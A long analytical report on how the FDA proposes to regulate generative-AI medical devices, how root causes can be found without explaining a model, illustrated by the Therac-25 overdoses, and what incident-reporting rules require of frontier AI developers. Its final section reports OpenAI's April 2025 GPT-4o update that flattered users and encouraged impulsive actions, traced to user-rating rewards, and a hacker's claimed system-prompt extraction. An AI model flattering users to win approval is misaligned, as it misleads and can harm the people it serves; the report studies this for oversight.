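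Makers cannot yet tell from the grid what evidence they need. Covington notes that the FDA has not matched regions of the grid to levels of testing, or explained how those regions relate to the three existing device classes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but warns against sharp boundaries. If a small difference in wording moved a device into a much stricter category, makers might design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk.

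### Testing a device as examiners test a doctor

The FDA reasons that if a device accepts open-ended inputs, its maker cannot test it on every possible case. The agency therefore proposes to assess the device's competence with a broad set of tests, followed by a check in more realistic conditions.

The tests, called benchmarking, involve no patients and would cover up to ten elements, depending on the device's use and risk. They fall into four groups.

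| Group | What the tests cover | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies, staying within the device's purpose, expressing uncertainty | A confident answer based on outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation, communication | A dose that ignores the patient's kidney function |
| Generalizability | Consistent answers, performance across groups of patients | Different advice when a patient rephrases the question |
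| Agentic ability | Planning several steps and using other software | An irreversible action without a human check |

The maker would have to test the finished device as patients or doctors will use it. Good results for the foundation model alone would not be enough, because the device's answers also depend on the maker's instructions to the model, the safety filters and the documents the model can retrieve.

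The FDA acknowledges that public benchmarks have weaknesses. The questions may have been in a foundation model's training data, so a high score could reflect memorization. If most models score close to 100%, the test no longer distinguishes good devices from better ones. The questions may also differ from those patients ask. The FDA is considering whether independent organizations could maintain the test data and run some of the tests. It would allow a language model to grade the answers but would expect it, like a human grader, to be independent of the device maker and the foundation model's developer.

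Benchmarking cannot show how people will use the device, so the FDA proposes a second stage called clinical confirmation. The maker could run the device on records of past patients, or run it alongside real care with its outputs hidden from staff, which the FDA calls shadow deployment. It could also test the device with trained actors who play patients, have clinicians judge the device's answers to real cases, or run a prospective study, which the FDA would not require for every device.

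For questions with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". About half of clinicians do better than the median, so a device could meet the second standard and still give worse advice than a patient's own doctor. Digital Health Insights adds that it is unclear how such a comparison would fit with legal liability for harm.

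Lenz thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, which makers already carry out. In her view, a harder problem is writing design requirements for a device whose outputs vary. Makers must derive their acceptance criteria from these requirements, and the FDA does not discuss how to write them. The Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" because it could imply a general, humanlike ability. The Chamber would prefer tests of specific tasks, such as recognizing when a patient needs urgent care. The FDA's ten elements already include such tasks, so the dispute is partly about how far a maker may generalize from them.

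### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

In the paper, the FDA asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors it more closely after sale. The maker could repeat the original benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could supervise the device.

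Innolitics, a consultancy that helps makers get devices authorized, has argued for this trade since 2024. A study done months before launch measures one version of the device on one group of patients. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted, and a company can pay for it out of its sales. Innolitics benefits if its clients reach the market sooner, but its argument holds up well for devices that keep changing, because each update makes evidence about an old version less relevant.

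The drawback is that patients use the device while the evidence comes in, and a small sample can miss rare but dangerous errors. A service with 100,000 conversations a month might have clinicians review 500 of them at random. If one conversation in 100 contained a dangerous error, the sample would almost certainly include at least one. If the rate were one in 1,000, about 100 conversations a month would contain such an error, but the sample would have only a 39% chance of including any of them. The maker could improve the odds by sampling more of the conversations that mention symptoms such as chest pain.

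Repeated benchmarks are better at detecting a change in the foundation model. In October 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether running the same test every night would reveal that a supplier had changed its model without notice. A sudden drop in the scores would show almost exactly when the change happened, though the test would miss new errors in situations it did not cover.

The FDA's ability to enforce the bargain is also doubtful. It can withhold authorization until a maker produces the evidence, but once the device is on sale, it would need another way to act against a maker that did not monitor the device as promised. Lenz suggests that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers, and that the FDA may have to update its quality-system regulation. Guidance on premarket approval and De Novo requests already allows makers to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness with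 data collected after sale, but in Lenz's experience the FDA has been reluctant to accept this.

The agency is trying a related approach in a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), which it announced in December 2025. The pilot covers digital devices for chronic conditions, with or without AI, and is linked to ACCESS, an experiment in which Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, pays for improvements in patients' health. For selected devices, the FDA can choose not to enforce certain requirements, including authorization before sale. In return, the makers collect performance data and share them with the agency. The FDA planned to select up to about ten makers in each of four clinical areas.

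TEMPO goes further than the trade-off in the discussion paper, because patients may use a device that the FDA has not authorized. The small number of makers limits the risk. But the FDA will learn little about rare failures, and even less about their causes, from data on average improvements in blood pressure or pain.

The trade makes most sense for devices whose errors do little harm, because the maker can learn from early mistakes without seriously hurting patients. If a device directs stroke treatment, patients could die from those mistakes.

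### What a foundation model master file would contain

The FDA asks how device makers should detect changes to a third party's model and which changes should need FDA permission. Some changes might need only a note in the maker's quality records, while others might need authorization before they take effect. A change plan could cover some of the updates in between, but it is of little use if the supplier changes the model without telling the device maker. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate the right to stay on a fixed version and to receive notice of changes.

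The FDA suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File" to give its reviewers more information about these models. The model's developer, or a platform that provides access to it, would submit information to the FDA in confidence. A device maker could refer to the file in its own application if the file's owner agreed. Innolitics lists the proposed contents, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its results for different groups of patients, its safeguards, the availability of audit logs and any commitments to give notice of updates.

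Submitting a file would not authorize the model for any medical use. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares the idea to the files the FDA uses for drugs. The manufacturer of a gel capsule may not want to share its ingredients, but the FDA needs to know them to assess a drug in that capsule. The comparison is less apt after the sale, because a capsule stays the same once it has left the factory, but a supplier that runs a foundation model on its own servers can change it in every device at once.

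After an incident, the file could help the FDA more than the device maker. If a device told a patient with chest pain to stay at home, FDA staff could check whether the developer already knew that its model tended to underestimate emergencies. They could also find other devices that cited the same file and check them for similar failures. But the FDA describes the file as a reference for reviews before sale, so it is unclear whether staff could use it in an investigation.

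The device maker must investigate, but it may be allowed to cite a confidential file without being allowed to read it. Rerunning the conversation also takes more than a description of the model. Investigators need the patient's exact messages, the instructions and documents the device gave the model, the settings, and access to the version that was running. If the supplier has retired that version, investigators may never be able to repeat the failure, even with a complete file.

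The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Device makers could create that incentive by preferring suppliers that have such a file. In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Act will require a supplier to agree in writing on the information it gives the device maker.

### Comments from doctors, patients and industry

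The FDA accepted comments until 19 October 2026 and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

Groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This is true of testing before sale, but monitoring afterwards also depends on hospitals' records of patient outcomes.

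The Chamber of Commerce, which represents both device makers and suppliers of foundation models, asks for clear criteria and worked examples. It opposes treating a device as riskier just because patients use it directly. A tool that helps a patient prepare for an appointment is less dangerous than one that recommends an immediate dose change. The FDA is concerned that patients are less able than clinicians to recognize a wrong answer. The two positions are compatible because the danger depends on whether anyone qualified will see the answer before the patient acts on it.

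When the FDA earlier sought views on monitoring AI devices in general, patients asked for stronger reporting after sale. Healthcare Dive reports that device companies urged the agency to rely on its existing rules. If the FDA now relaxes its requirements before sale and companies succeed in resisting new duties afterwards, patients will face more risk without the added monitoring meant to offset it.

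### How far a device resembles a licensed doctor

Several researchers have proposed licensing clinical AI much as doctors are licensed. Awesome Capital's *Should The FDA Require "Clinical Licensure" of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026) describes one such proposal by Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues. The FDA borrows the method of assessment but does not propose licensing devices. Some doctors want to rule out licensing altogether, and a resolution submitted to the American Medical Association in March (AMA, 2026) proposed model legislation to prevent the licensing of AI "providers".

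None of the FDA's ten benchmark elements requires a mechanistic explanation, and the comparison with doctors supports the FDA on this point. Licensing boards let doctors treat patients based on exams and supervised practice, without any account of how their brains reach a diagnosis. The FDA already authorizes narrower AI devices based on tested performance, so the main change would be to rely on tests of a sample of a much wider range of abilities.

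Devices are easier to examine than doctors in one respect. A maker can give a device the same case a thousand times, changing only the patient's age, and see whether the advice changes. An examiner cannot do this with a doctor, because the doctor would remember the previous question.

However, exam results predict a model's behavior elsewhere less reliably than a doctor's. An examiner can assume that a doctor who calculates a difficult dose correctly will also understand a simple question in unfamiliar words. A language model may calculate the dose correctly and still fail the simple question, so the FDA wants makers to test different phrasings. A supplier can also replace the model overnight, and the earlier results may not apply to the new one.

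Doctors can also report what they noticed and intended when they made a mistake. Their memories may be wrong or self-serving, but a board can compare their account with the notes and colleagues' testimony. A language model can produce an equally fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

A device's mistakes can also affect far more patients than a doctor's. A doctor with a dangerous habit harms only that doctor's patients, and a board can suspend the doctor while others continue to work. A similar fault in a widely used device can affect patients in thousands of hospitals on the same day, and other devices built on the same foundation model may share it.

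## Establishing a cause without explaining the model's internal workings

Device makers misidentified the causes of failures long before their products contained trained models. A well-documented case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. A programmer had written its software by hand, so anyone with the code could in principle find out why it failed. Even so, the maker first repaired a part that may have had nothing to do with the injury under investigation.

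### A plausible cause that nobody tested

Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government records. The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing a much stronger electron beam at a target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the turntable was in the wrong position, a dangerously concentrated beam could reach the patient. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate hardware to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied mostly on software.

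In July 1985 a Therac-25 in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator entered the command to proceed, which was normal practice, and the machine stopped again. After five attempts the patient had received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

The maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could not reproduce the failure. Its engineers suspected one of the small switches that indicated the turntable's position to the computer. When they simulated the suspected faults, they found that an error in one switch could make the position ambiguous. AECL redesigned the system to tolerate such an error and told hospitals that the hazard had fallen by a factor of at least 100,000. Yet in its final report to the FDA, AECL admitted that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause of the accident".

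That December, a modified machine in Yakima, Washington, overdosed another patient. AECL told the hospital that no malfunction or operator error could have caused the burns, and the staff eventually recorded "cause unknown". AECL's safety claim rested on its untested explanation of the earlier failure, and the hospital's physicist later wrote that the claim had persuaded the staff to rule out the machine.

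In March 1986 a man in Tyler, Texas, received a fatal radiation overdose from a Therac-25 radiotherapy machine. Engineers from AECL, the manufacturer, tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the failure and suggested an electrical fault. An independent firm found none, so the hospital began using the machine again on 7 April. Four days later the machine gave a second patient a fatal overdose.

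This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, reproduced the failure with the operator, who remembered typing "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons and then going back to correct it. They found that the overdose occurred only if the correction was fast. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that speed mattered. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and could miss a correction made during that time, which left one part of the machine set for X-rays and another for electrons.

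A different error caused a sixth overdose in January 1987, again in Yakima. Whenever a counter returned to zero, on every 256th pass, the software skipped its check of the turntable. Ed Miller of the FDA thought this had probably happened in Hamilton too. Leveson and Turner agree that software was the likelier cause there, though nobody can now establish which error was responsible.

AECL gave a plausible account of the Hamilton overdose and found a real weakness, but it never made a faulty switch produce an overdose, so it had no evidence that a better switch would prevent one. Hager could produce the Tyler failure at will, but his discovery did not reveal the counter error. Leveson and Turner write that "there is always another software bug" and warn against assuming that fixing one error makes a system safe.

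The final remedy therefore included hardware that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software was doing. In a 1987 paper, Miller admitted that the FDA could not be sure it had found every software problem, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results.

### What makes something a cause

For an investigator, a cause is something that changes the outcome when it alone is changed. The fast correction in Tyler fits this definition. Hager showed this by working at the keyboard, without the source code, which AECL refused to give to hospitals.

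AECL first told hospitals to remove the cap from the key that moved the cursor back and to tape over the contacts, a remedy that also did not depend on the code. Once programmers understood the error, they could make the software detect late corrections, and operators could use the key again. Knowing the mechanism led to a better repair, but without it Hager had already found a cause and hospitals could already protect their next patients.

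The same error existed in the Therac-20. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that the machine's fuses blew as often as three times a week when a new class of students started using it, then not at all for months. New students made many odd corrections at the keyboard, and the timing led him to suspect that these were the cause. He confirmed it by trying different sequences of corrections and finding some that blew the fuses. No patients were hurt, because the Therac-20's separate hardware kept the beam off.

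An event can have several causes. A slower typist, a correct program or a hardware interlock would each have prevented the Tyler overdoses. The maker needs a cause it can change reliably, and it can add an interlock far more reliably than it can control how fast people type. An investigator does not have to decide which cause was the "real" one.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work, as the philosopher Alex John London argued in a 2019 discussion of AI. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilizes mood. London thinks the results of careful trials are often more trustworthy than the theories that supposedly explain them. For example, surgeons treating breast cancer long preferred to remove as much of the breast as possible because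 a theory of how cancer spreads suggested that this would stop it from returning. Trials eventually proved the theory wrong.

London concludes that a general rule favouring explainable models could lead to deaths if those models were less accurate. London recommends that regulators instead limit each model to the specific tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, and keep checking it in use.

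The standard example in this debate is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. The researchers preferred a less accurate model whose weights they could read and correct. London replies that the original model was right about the risk under normal care, and would have been wrong only if a hospital had used it to decide who needed intensive care. This is a good diagnosis, but London could make it only because somebody had noticed the strange result for asthma, which might have stayed hidden in a model that nobody can read.

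The argument also deals mainly with whether to use a model at all. An investigator's work begins after a product that works well on average has harmed someone. Drug safety specialists face the same problem, and they have ways to identify a cause without knowing the mechanism.

Suppose a patient gets a rash after starting a new drug. The doctor stops the drug, and the rash clears. This is some evidence that the drug caused it, although the rash might have cleared anyway. If the patient takes the drug again and the rash comes back, the evidence is much stronger. Doctors rarely try this after a dangerous reaction, so researchers also compare rates. If 30 of every 1,000 users get a rash, compared with 10 of every 1,000 similar people who don't take the drug, the drug probably accounts for about 20 of the 30 cases, though the comparison can't identify which 20.

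A locked model is easier to investigate than a drug. Re-exposure puts nobody at risk, because the investigator only has to rerun the stored image. The investigator can also compare the same patient's result with and without the suspected cause, whereas a doctor cannot observe a patient with and without a drug at the same time. The investigator can therefore identify the individual cases in which the suspected cause made the difference.

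Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reject the comparison with drugs. They point out that only specialists may operate radiography machines, because hospitals want users who understand how complex equipment can fail. They also consider it a shortcoming that nobody can explain how some drugs work, and see no reason to accept the same shortcoming in AI if a more transparent tool is affordable. Their most relevant point for investigators is that a model's accuracy may drift when a hospital buys a new scanner, whereas aspirin's chemistry stays the same.

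### A scanner and its sharpening filter

Suppose a maker has 200 stored images, each with a confirmed tumour, and its locked model misses 24 of them. The misses are concentrated in images from one scanner, which sharpens each image with a filter before sending it to the model. An investigator then reruns the model on the unsharpened versions of those images.

| Images | Missed tumours | Share missed |
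|---|---|---|
| One scanner, with its sharpening filter | 18 of 60 | 30% |
| The same 60 images without the filter | 4 of 60 | 6.7% |
| Other scanners | 6 of 140 | 4.3% |

If the scanner made no difference, about seven of the 24 misses would have come from it. Chance alone would produce 18 or more from that scanner less than once in 500,000 times. This would be hard to dismiss as luck even if the investigator had first compared dozens of other groups, such as age bands and hospitals.

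But the difference in rates does not prove that the scanner is at fault, because the hospital that owns it may treat patients with smaller tumours, which are harder for any model to detect. Removing the filter deals with this objection. The patients, the tumours and the model are the same in both runs, so the filter must be responsible for any difference between their results.

The investigator can also try the equivalent of re-exposure by applying the filter to the 140 images from other scanners. If the number of misses rises well above six, the filter causes misses on its own. If it stays at six, the filter probably causes them only in combination with something else about the first scanner.

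At the other scanners' rate, the model would have missed two or three of the 60 tumours, so there were about 15 extra misses. Removing the filter eliminated 14 misses. For any patient whose tumour the model now finds, the investigator can say that the model would have found it without the filter. This doesn't establish whether the radiologist would then have acted on it.

The maker cannot yet call this a successful corrective action. All 200 images contain tumours, so the test doesn't measure false alarms. If removing the filter simply raises every score, the model will find more tumours, but more healthy people will also be sent for biopsies. The total could also hide new mistakes, because the model might have found 15 of the tumours it had missed and lost one it used to find.

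The experiment also does not show why the filter matters. Sharpening might make a tumour's edge look like harmless tissue, or it might erase faint details. The training data might also have contained few sharpened images. The right repair depends on the explanation. Retraining on sharpened images could help if the training data contained too few of them, but it could not restore details that the filter had erased. The maker can test these explanations without explaining the model's internal computation, by varying the strength of the filter or by retraining the model and comparing the results.

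The maker also does not know what else would make the model fail. Another brand's filter or a routine scanner update might change images in a similar way and cause the model to miss tumours again. The reason the model still misses ten tumours is also unknown.

### When a tested cause is not enough

The filter example works because the maker has many failures to compare and a suspected cause that it can remove, but an investigation may lack either. After the last Therac-25 accident, investigators needed to understand the mechanism. The machine appeared to work perfectly in AECL's tests, and investigators could not reproduce the overdose. They spent a week checking the hardware and found the counter error only when they turned to the software. The failure occurred only if the operator pressed a button at the exact moment the counter reached zero, so investigators could have tested for a long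 time without seeing it. An engineer who had read the code could predict that the software would skip the check on one pass in every 256.

Nobody can yet read a trained model in this way, so its maker must rely on testing. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error on one image in 10,000. A maker with 30,000 test images would expect only three such errors, too few to reveal a pattern like the one with the filter. Showing that a repair worked is just as hard. If the new version makes no such error on 3,000 images, the maker can only be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000, at the same confidence level, would take around 30,000 images without an error. For TruDi, the surgical navigation system, the public record contains too few injuries and too little detail for outsiders to make such a comparison.

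A repair may also fail to cover similar cases. A mechanistic explanation should help by predicting which other inputs will trigger the same fault, but it is no guarantee. Programmers understood the Tyler error completely and still did not find the counter error until it had hurt someone. AECL later hired a consultant to read the code behind the machine's most dangerous functions. For two of them, the consultant found no faulty path but could not be confident that they were reliable because the code was so complex. In response, AECL added interlocks that did not depend on the computer. The maker of a trained model can add similar protection, for instance a simple program that rejects any recommended dose above a fixed limit.

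The best reason to examine a model's internal workings is that some models rely on irrelevant cues. According to *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that models for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays were responding to small markers that technicians place in the picture. Such a marker can reveal which hospital took the X-ray. If one hospital treats many more pneumonia patients than another, a model can score well by recognizing the hospital. In 2021 DeGrave and colleagues found that models for detecting COVID-19 had learned quirks in how hospitals took their images instead of signs of the disease.

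A model that relies on a cue that predicts the correct answer only at the hospitals that supplied its training data can pass tests on images from those hospitals, but it may fail as soon as another hospital starts using it. The maker would then see accuracy drop without any change to the model, and might wrongly attribute the drop to the new hospital's patients.

*Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a British research group on causality in healthcare AI, describes a model that correctly classified a brain scan as showing a tumour but relied on the patient's eyeball. Developers often prevent this error by digitally removing the eyes and skull from scans before training, which they can do without knowing how a network would use an eyeball.

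Researchers discovered these cues by studying how models behaved. *Spurious Attention Heads* describes the phenomenon as established but its mechanism as unknown, and it reports no earlier study that located the responsible components in this kind of medical model. An investigator can therefore expose an irrelevant cue without explaining the mechanism, but only after somebody suspects the cue. People thought of markers and eyeballs because they are easy to see, but a model could also rely on a faint texture that nobody would think to remove.

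### What explanation tools add

Explanation tools might suggest possible causes that people would not think of. For medical images, the usual tool is a heat map, also called a saliency map, which colours the parts of the picture that supposedly influenced the output most. It marks a place in the image but does not describe what the model computed from it, so it is not a mechanistic explanation.

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes explanation tools from models simple enough to read directly. An explanation tool typically fits a second, simpler model to the outputs of the original model. The simpler model can never match the original perfectly, because the original would then be unnecessary. The reasons the tool gives may therefore not be the actual reasons for an output, and users end up with what the paper calls "ersatz understanding".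 The tool can also give very different explanations for two nearly identical images.

Babic and colleagues expect explanation tools to confuse investigations into mistakes, especially when a device combines several models and each needs its own partial explanation. They want regulators to ask for good clinical trials of riskier devices instead. They make an exception for decisions such as who gets a scarce dialysis machine, where fairness may justify an interpretable model even if it is less accurate.

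According to Cinà and colleagues' summary, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) similarly argues that explanations can help describe how a model behaves in general, but that a doctor usually cannot judge whether the explanation for one patient makes sense. For example, if a heat map highlights a kidney, the model may have recognized the kidney or reacted to something else in the same place. *To explain or not to explain?* adds experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to spot.

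Cinà and colleagues accept much of this but think it applies mainly to images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. With health records, a tool might report that a patient's glucose level drove the prediction, and a doctor can judge whether it should have. They also think trials and explanations can be used together, since an explanation might expose an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. They argue that misuse of explanations is no reason to abandon them, just as researchers' frequent misuse of p-values is no reason to give up significance tests. A review of the debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against unexplainable models that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

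The disagreement matters less for investigators than for doctors, who can't stop to test an explanation while a patient waits. Babic and colleagues accept that researchers can use explanation tools to generate hypotheses and then test them. An investigator can do the same by removing whatever the heat map highlights and running the model again. If the output stays the same, the investigator drops that hypothesis and has lost only some time.

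A heat map is more useful to an investigator the more often it highlights the right place. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, calls a map faithful if it identifies every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. The earlier research it reviews found that some methods could be insensitive to changes in the model's parameters, and that several did little better than a random ranking of the image's features. It also found that imperceptible changes to an image could alter the map.

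The tests can also mislead. If a researcher covers part of a scan with a uniform patch, the model's output may change because its training images contained no such patches, even if the covered region didn't matter. The same can happen when an investigator paints over a suspicious marker, so it is safer to replace the marker with the kind of background a real image would have there.

A 2022 study compared seven heat map methods with human experts on ten conditions commonly diagnosed from chest X-rays. According to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*, the researchers concluded that the maps were "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". But a map that disagrees with an expert is not always wrong. If a model relies on an eyeball, an accurate map should highlight it even though no radiologist would.

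*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) avoids this problem by also testing causes directly. It ran three checks on vision-language models, which take in images and text together. The first two tested whether the area highlighted by the heat map overlapped the marked abnormality more than it overlapped boxes placed elsewhere, and whether it matched radiologists' outlines. The third covered the image one patch at a time, with 256 runs per case, to see whether the highlighted patches affected the answer. Every medical vision-language model failed at least one check, while ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three. Heat maps may therefore be a reasonable way to find possible causes of failure in today's narrow devices, but a poor one for the more general devices that makers now want to sell.

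*Feature salience* (2026), which experimented with watermarks and changes in lightness, concludes that explanations respond to how much a feature stands out rather than how useful it is for the task. A saliency map could therefore lead an investigator to suspect a bright marker that the model ignores. A single map can also miss a cue that the model uses, so *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines the maps from many images into a table of image regions. The method detected irrelevant cues even when they appeared in only a small fraction of the images, though the test included no medical images.

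Some newer tools examine the model's internal activity, which brings them closer to a mechanistic explanation. A sparse autoencoder, which researchers also use on frontier models, breaks that activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) applied the method to foundation models for medical images and found features that correspond to anatomy and that people can describe in words. An investigator might one day find among such features one for a hospital's marker that nobody had suspected.

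A feature with a convincing name is only a plausible cause, like AECL's switch. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) warns that one feature can do different things in different situations. If engineers suppress a feature that links gender with profession, the repair may fail on inputs where the two aren't correlated. They have to change the feature, measure the effect and repeat the test on new kinds of input, as they would with a filter.

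Makers could also build models that are easier to interpret from the start. The philosopher Grote discusses a neural network for mammograms that imitates how radiologists reason from earlier cases. Grote doubts that designers can make such models fully interpretable but considers a more moderate version promising for clinical use. This approach could help with future devices, but not with failures of devices already in hospitals.

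### Which parts of root-cause analysis survive

Reproducing the failure remains the right first step, and it is easier with a locked model than it was with the Therac-25, but it depends on records. When hospitals asked AECL for a printed log to help them diagnose faults, the company answered that the machine had too little memory. Makers can no longer cite a lack of memory as an excuse for failing to keep an image and a version number. Reproducing the failure may be impossible with an adaptive model or one that its supplier has retired.

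The maker can also still test for a cause by changing one thing at a time, which AECL did not do in Hamilton. Retraining is a poor substitute, because a new version can perform better without anyone learning what was wrong with the old one. The maker should look for the cause before it retrains.

Verification, too, is still possible, but it takes much more work because a change that improves results on one kind of image can worsen them on another. It also requires someone to read the results. When AECL sent the FDA its test data for the Tyler repair, a reviewer noticed that the data "prove the exact opposite result". AECL explained that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly.

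With a trained model, investigators cannot keep asking "why" until they reach a defective part. In the scanner example, the model missed tumours because of the filter, but investigators can only guess why the filter had that effect. They can usually describe the link between cause and outcome only as a change in the input followed by a change in the output. Clause 8.5.2 of the quality standard does not appear to require more. A recorded cause such as "software design" does not meet even this requirement, because it does not specify anything an investigator could change and test.

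Makers also cannot assume that a repair for one failure covers all similar ones. An engineer who examines a cracked hose can explain which other hoses will crack, but the images a model processes in similar ways may not be the ones a doctor would consider similar. The maker of the tumour detector could record that removing the filter cut the misses from 18 to 4 in 60 images, that it does not know why, and that it has not tested other filters. A regulator could then ask for those tests, or limit the device to unsharpened images until the maker has done them.

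## What device practice suggests for the oversight of frontier AI models

A device maker can show a regulator that removing a filter made its tumour detector miss fewer tumours, even if nobody can explain the detector's computation. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, rarely have to show anyone what caused a failure. Most of the new laws on these models require only a prompt report that something went wrong. The best public accounts of why a model failed come from developers or testers who chose to publish them.

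### Which rules require a cause

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out how they can comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary, but developers that sign it take on detailed duties, including one in the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), to report "a root cause analysis".

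In this analysis, the developer describes the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The developer does not have to explain the model's internal computation. The wording does not mention training either, though a developer could list a training decision as a factor.

The initial report covers matters such as the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response, but it does not need to include the root-cause analysis. The deadline is two days if the model seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report with that analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident. The developer has to report only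 "to the best of their knowledge", so one that investigated honestly and found no cause would probably comply.

Three American states have passed their own laws. Brookings gives the deadlines below for California, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives those for New York, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) gives those for Illinois.

| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Does the developer have to report a cause? |
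|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, by the final report |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat to the public | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |

According to Counsel Stack's copy of the law, a California report gives the date, the reasons the event counts as a "critical safety incident", a short plain-language description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. IRMI, an insurance publisher, lists the same four items for New York, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* lists the first three for Illinois. A developer could supply all of them without investigating the incident.

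Most causes can't be found within 72 hours, so it makes sense to leave them out of a first report. American device makers can also report before they know the cause, but their final report should add a conclusion. The state lists include no equivalent of that conclusion.

Illinois will also require annual audits of large developers from 1 January 2028. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explain each deviation. The developer keeps the report for the life of the model plus five years. These audits resemble a notified body's audit of a quality system. The auditor might discover that a developer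 reported an incident late, but would not have to find out why the model failed.

The state duties may not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked draft of a federal bill from the AI developer Anthropic. The draft would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz doubted it was better than passing nothing.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

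OpenAI noticed the problem within days. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company monitored user feedback and internal signals over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

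OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to training, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals are used to score them, and OpenAI adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

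There is good evidence that the update caused the problem, because the behaviour appeared with the new version and OpenAI removed it by restoring the old one. It is much less clear which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI names three changes, involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, and says there were others. It could have separated the effects of those three by training eight versions, one for each combination, and measuring how sycophantic each was, but it published no such experiment.

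A rival explanation was that changes to the system prompt caused the flattery. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could account for it. OpenAI's emergency change to the prompt did reduce the problem, but it could have done so even if the prompt was not the cause. Running the new weights with the old prompt, and the old weights with the new prompt, would help settle the question, but only OpenAI had everything needed to do this.

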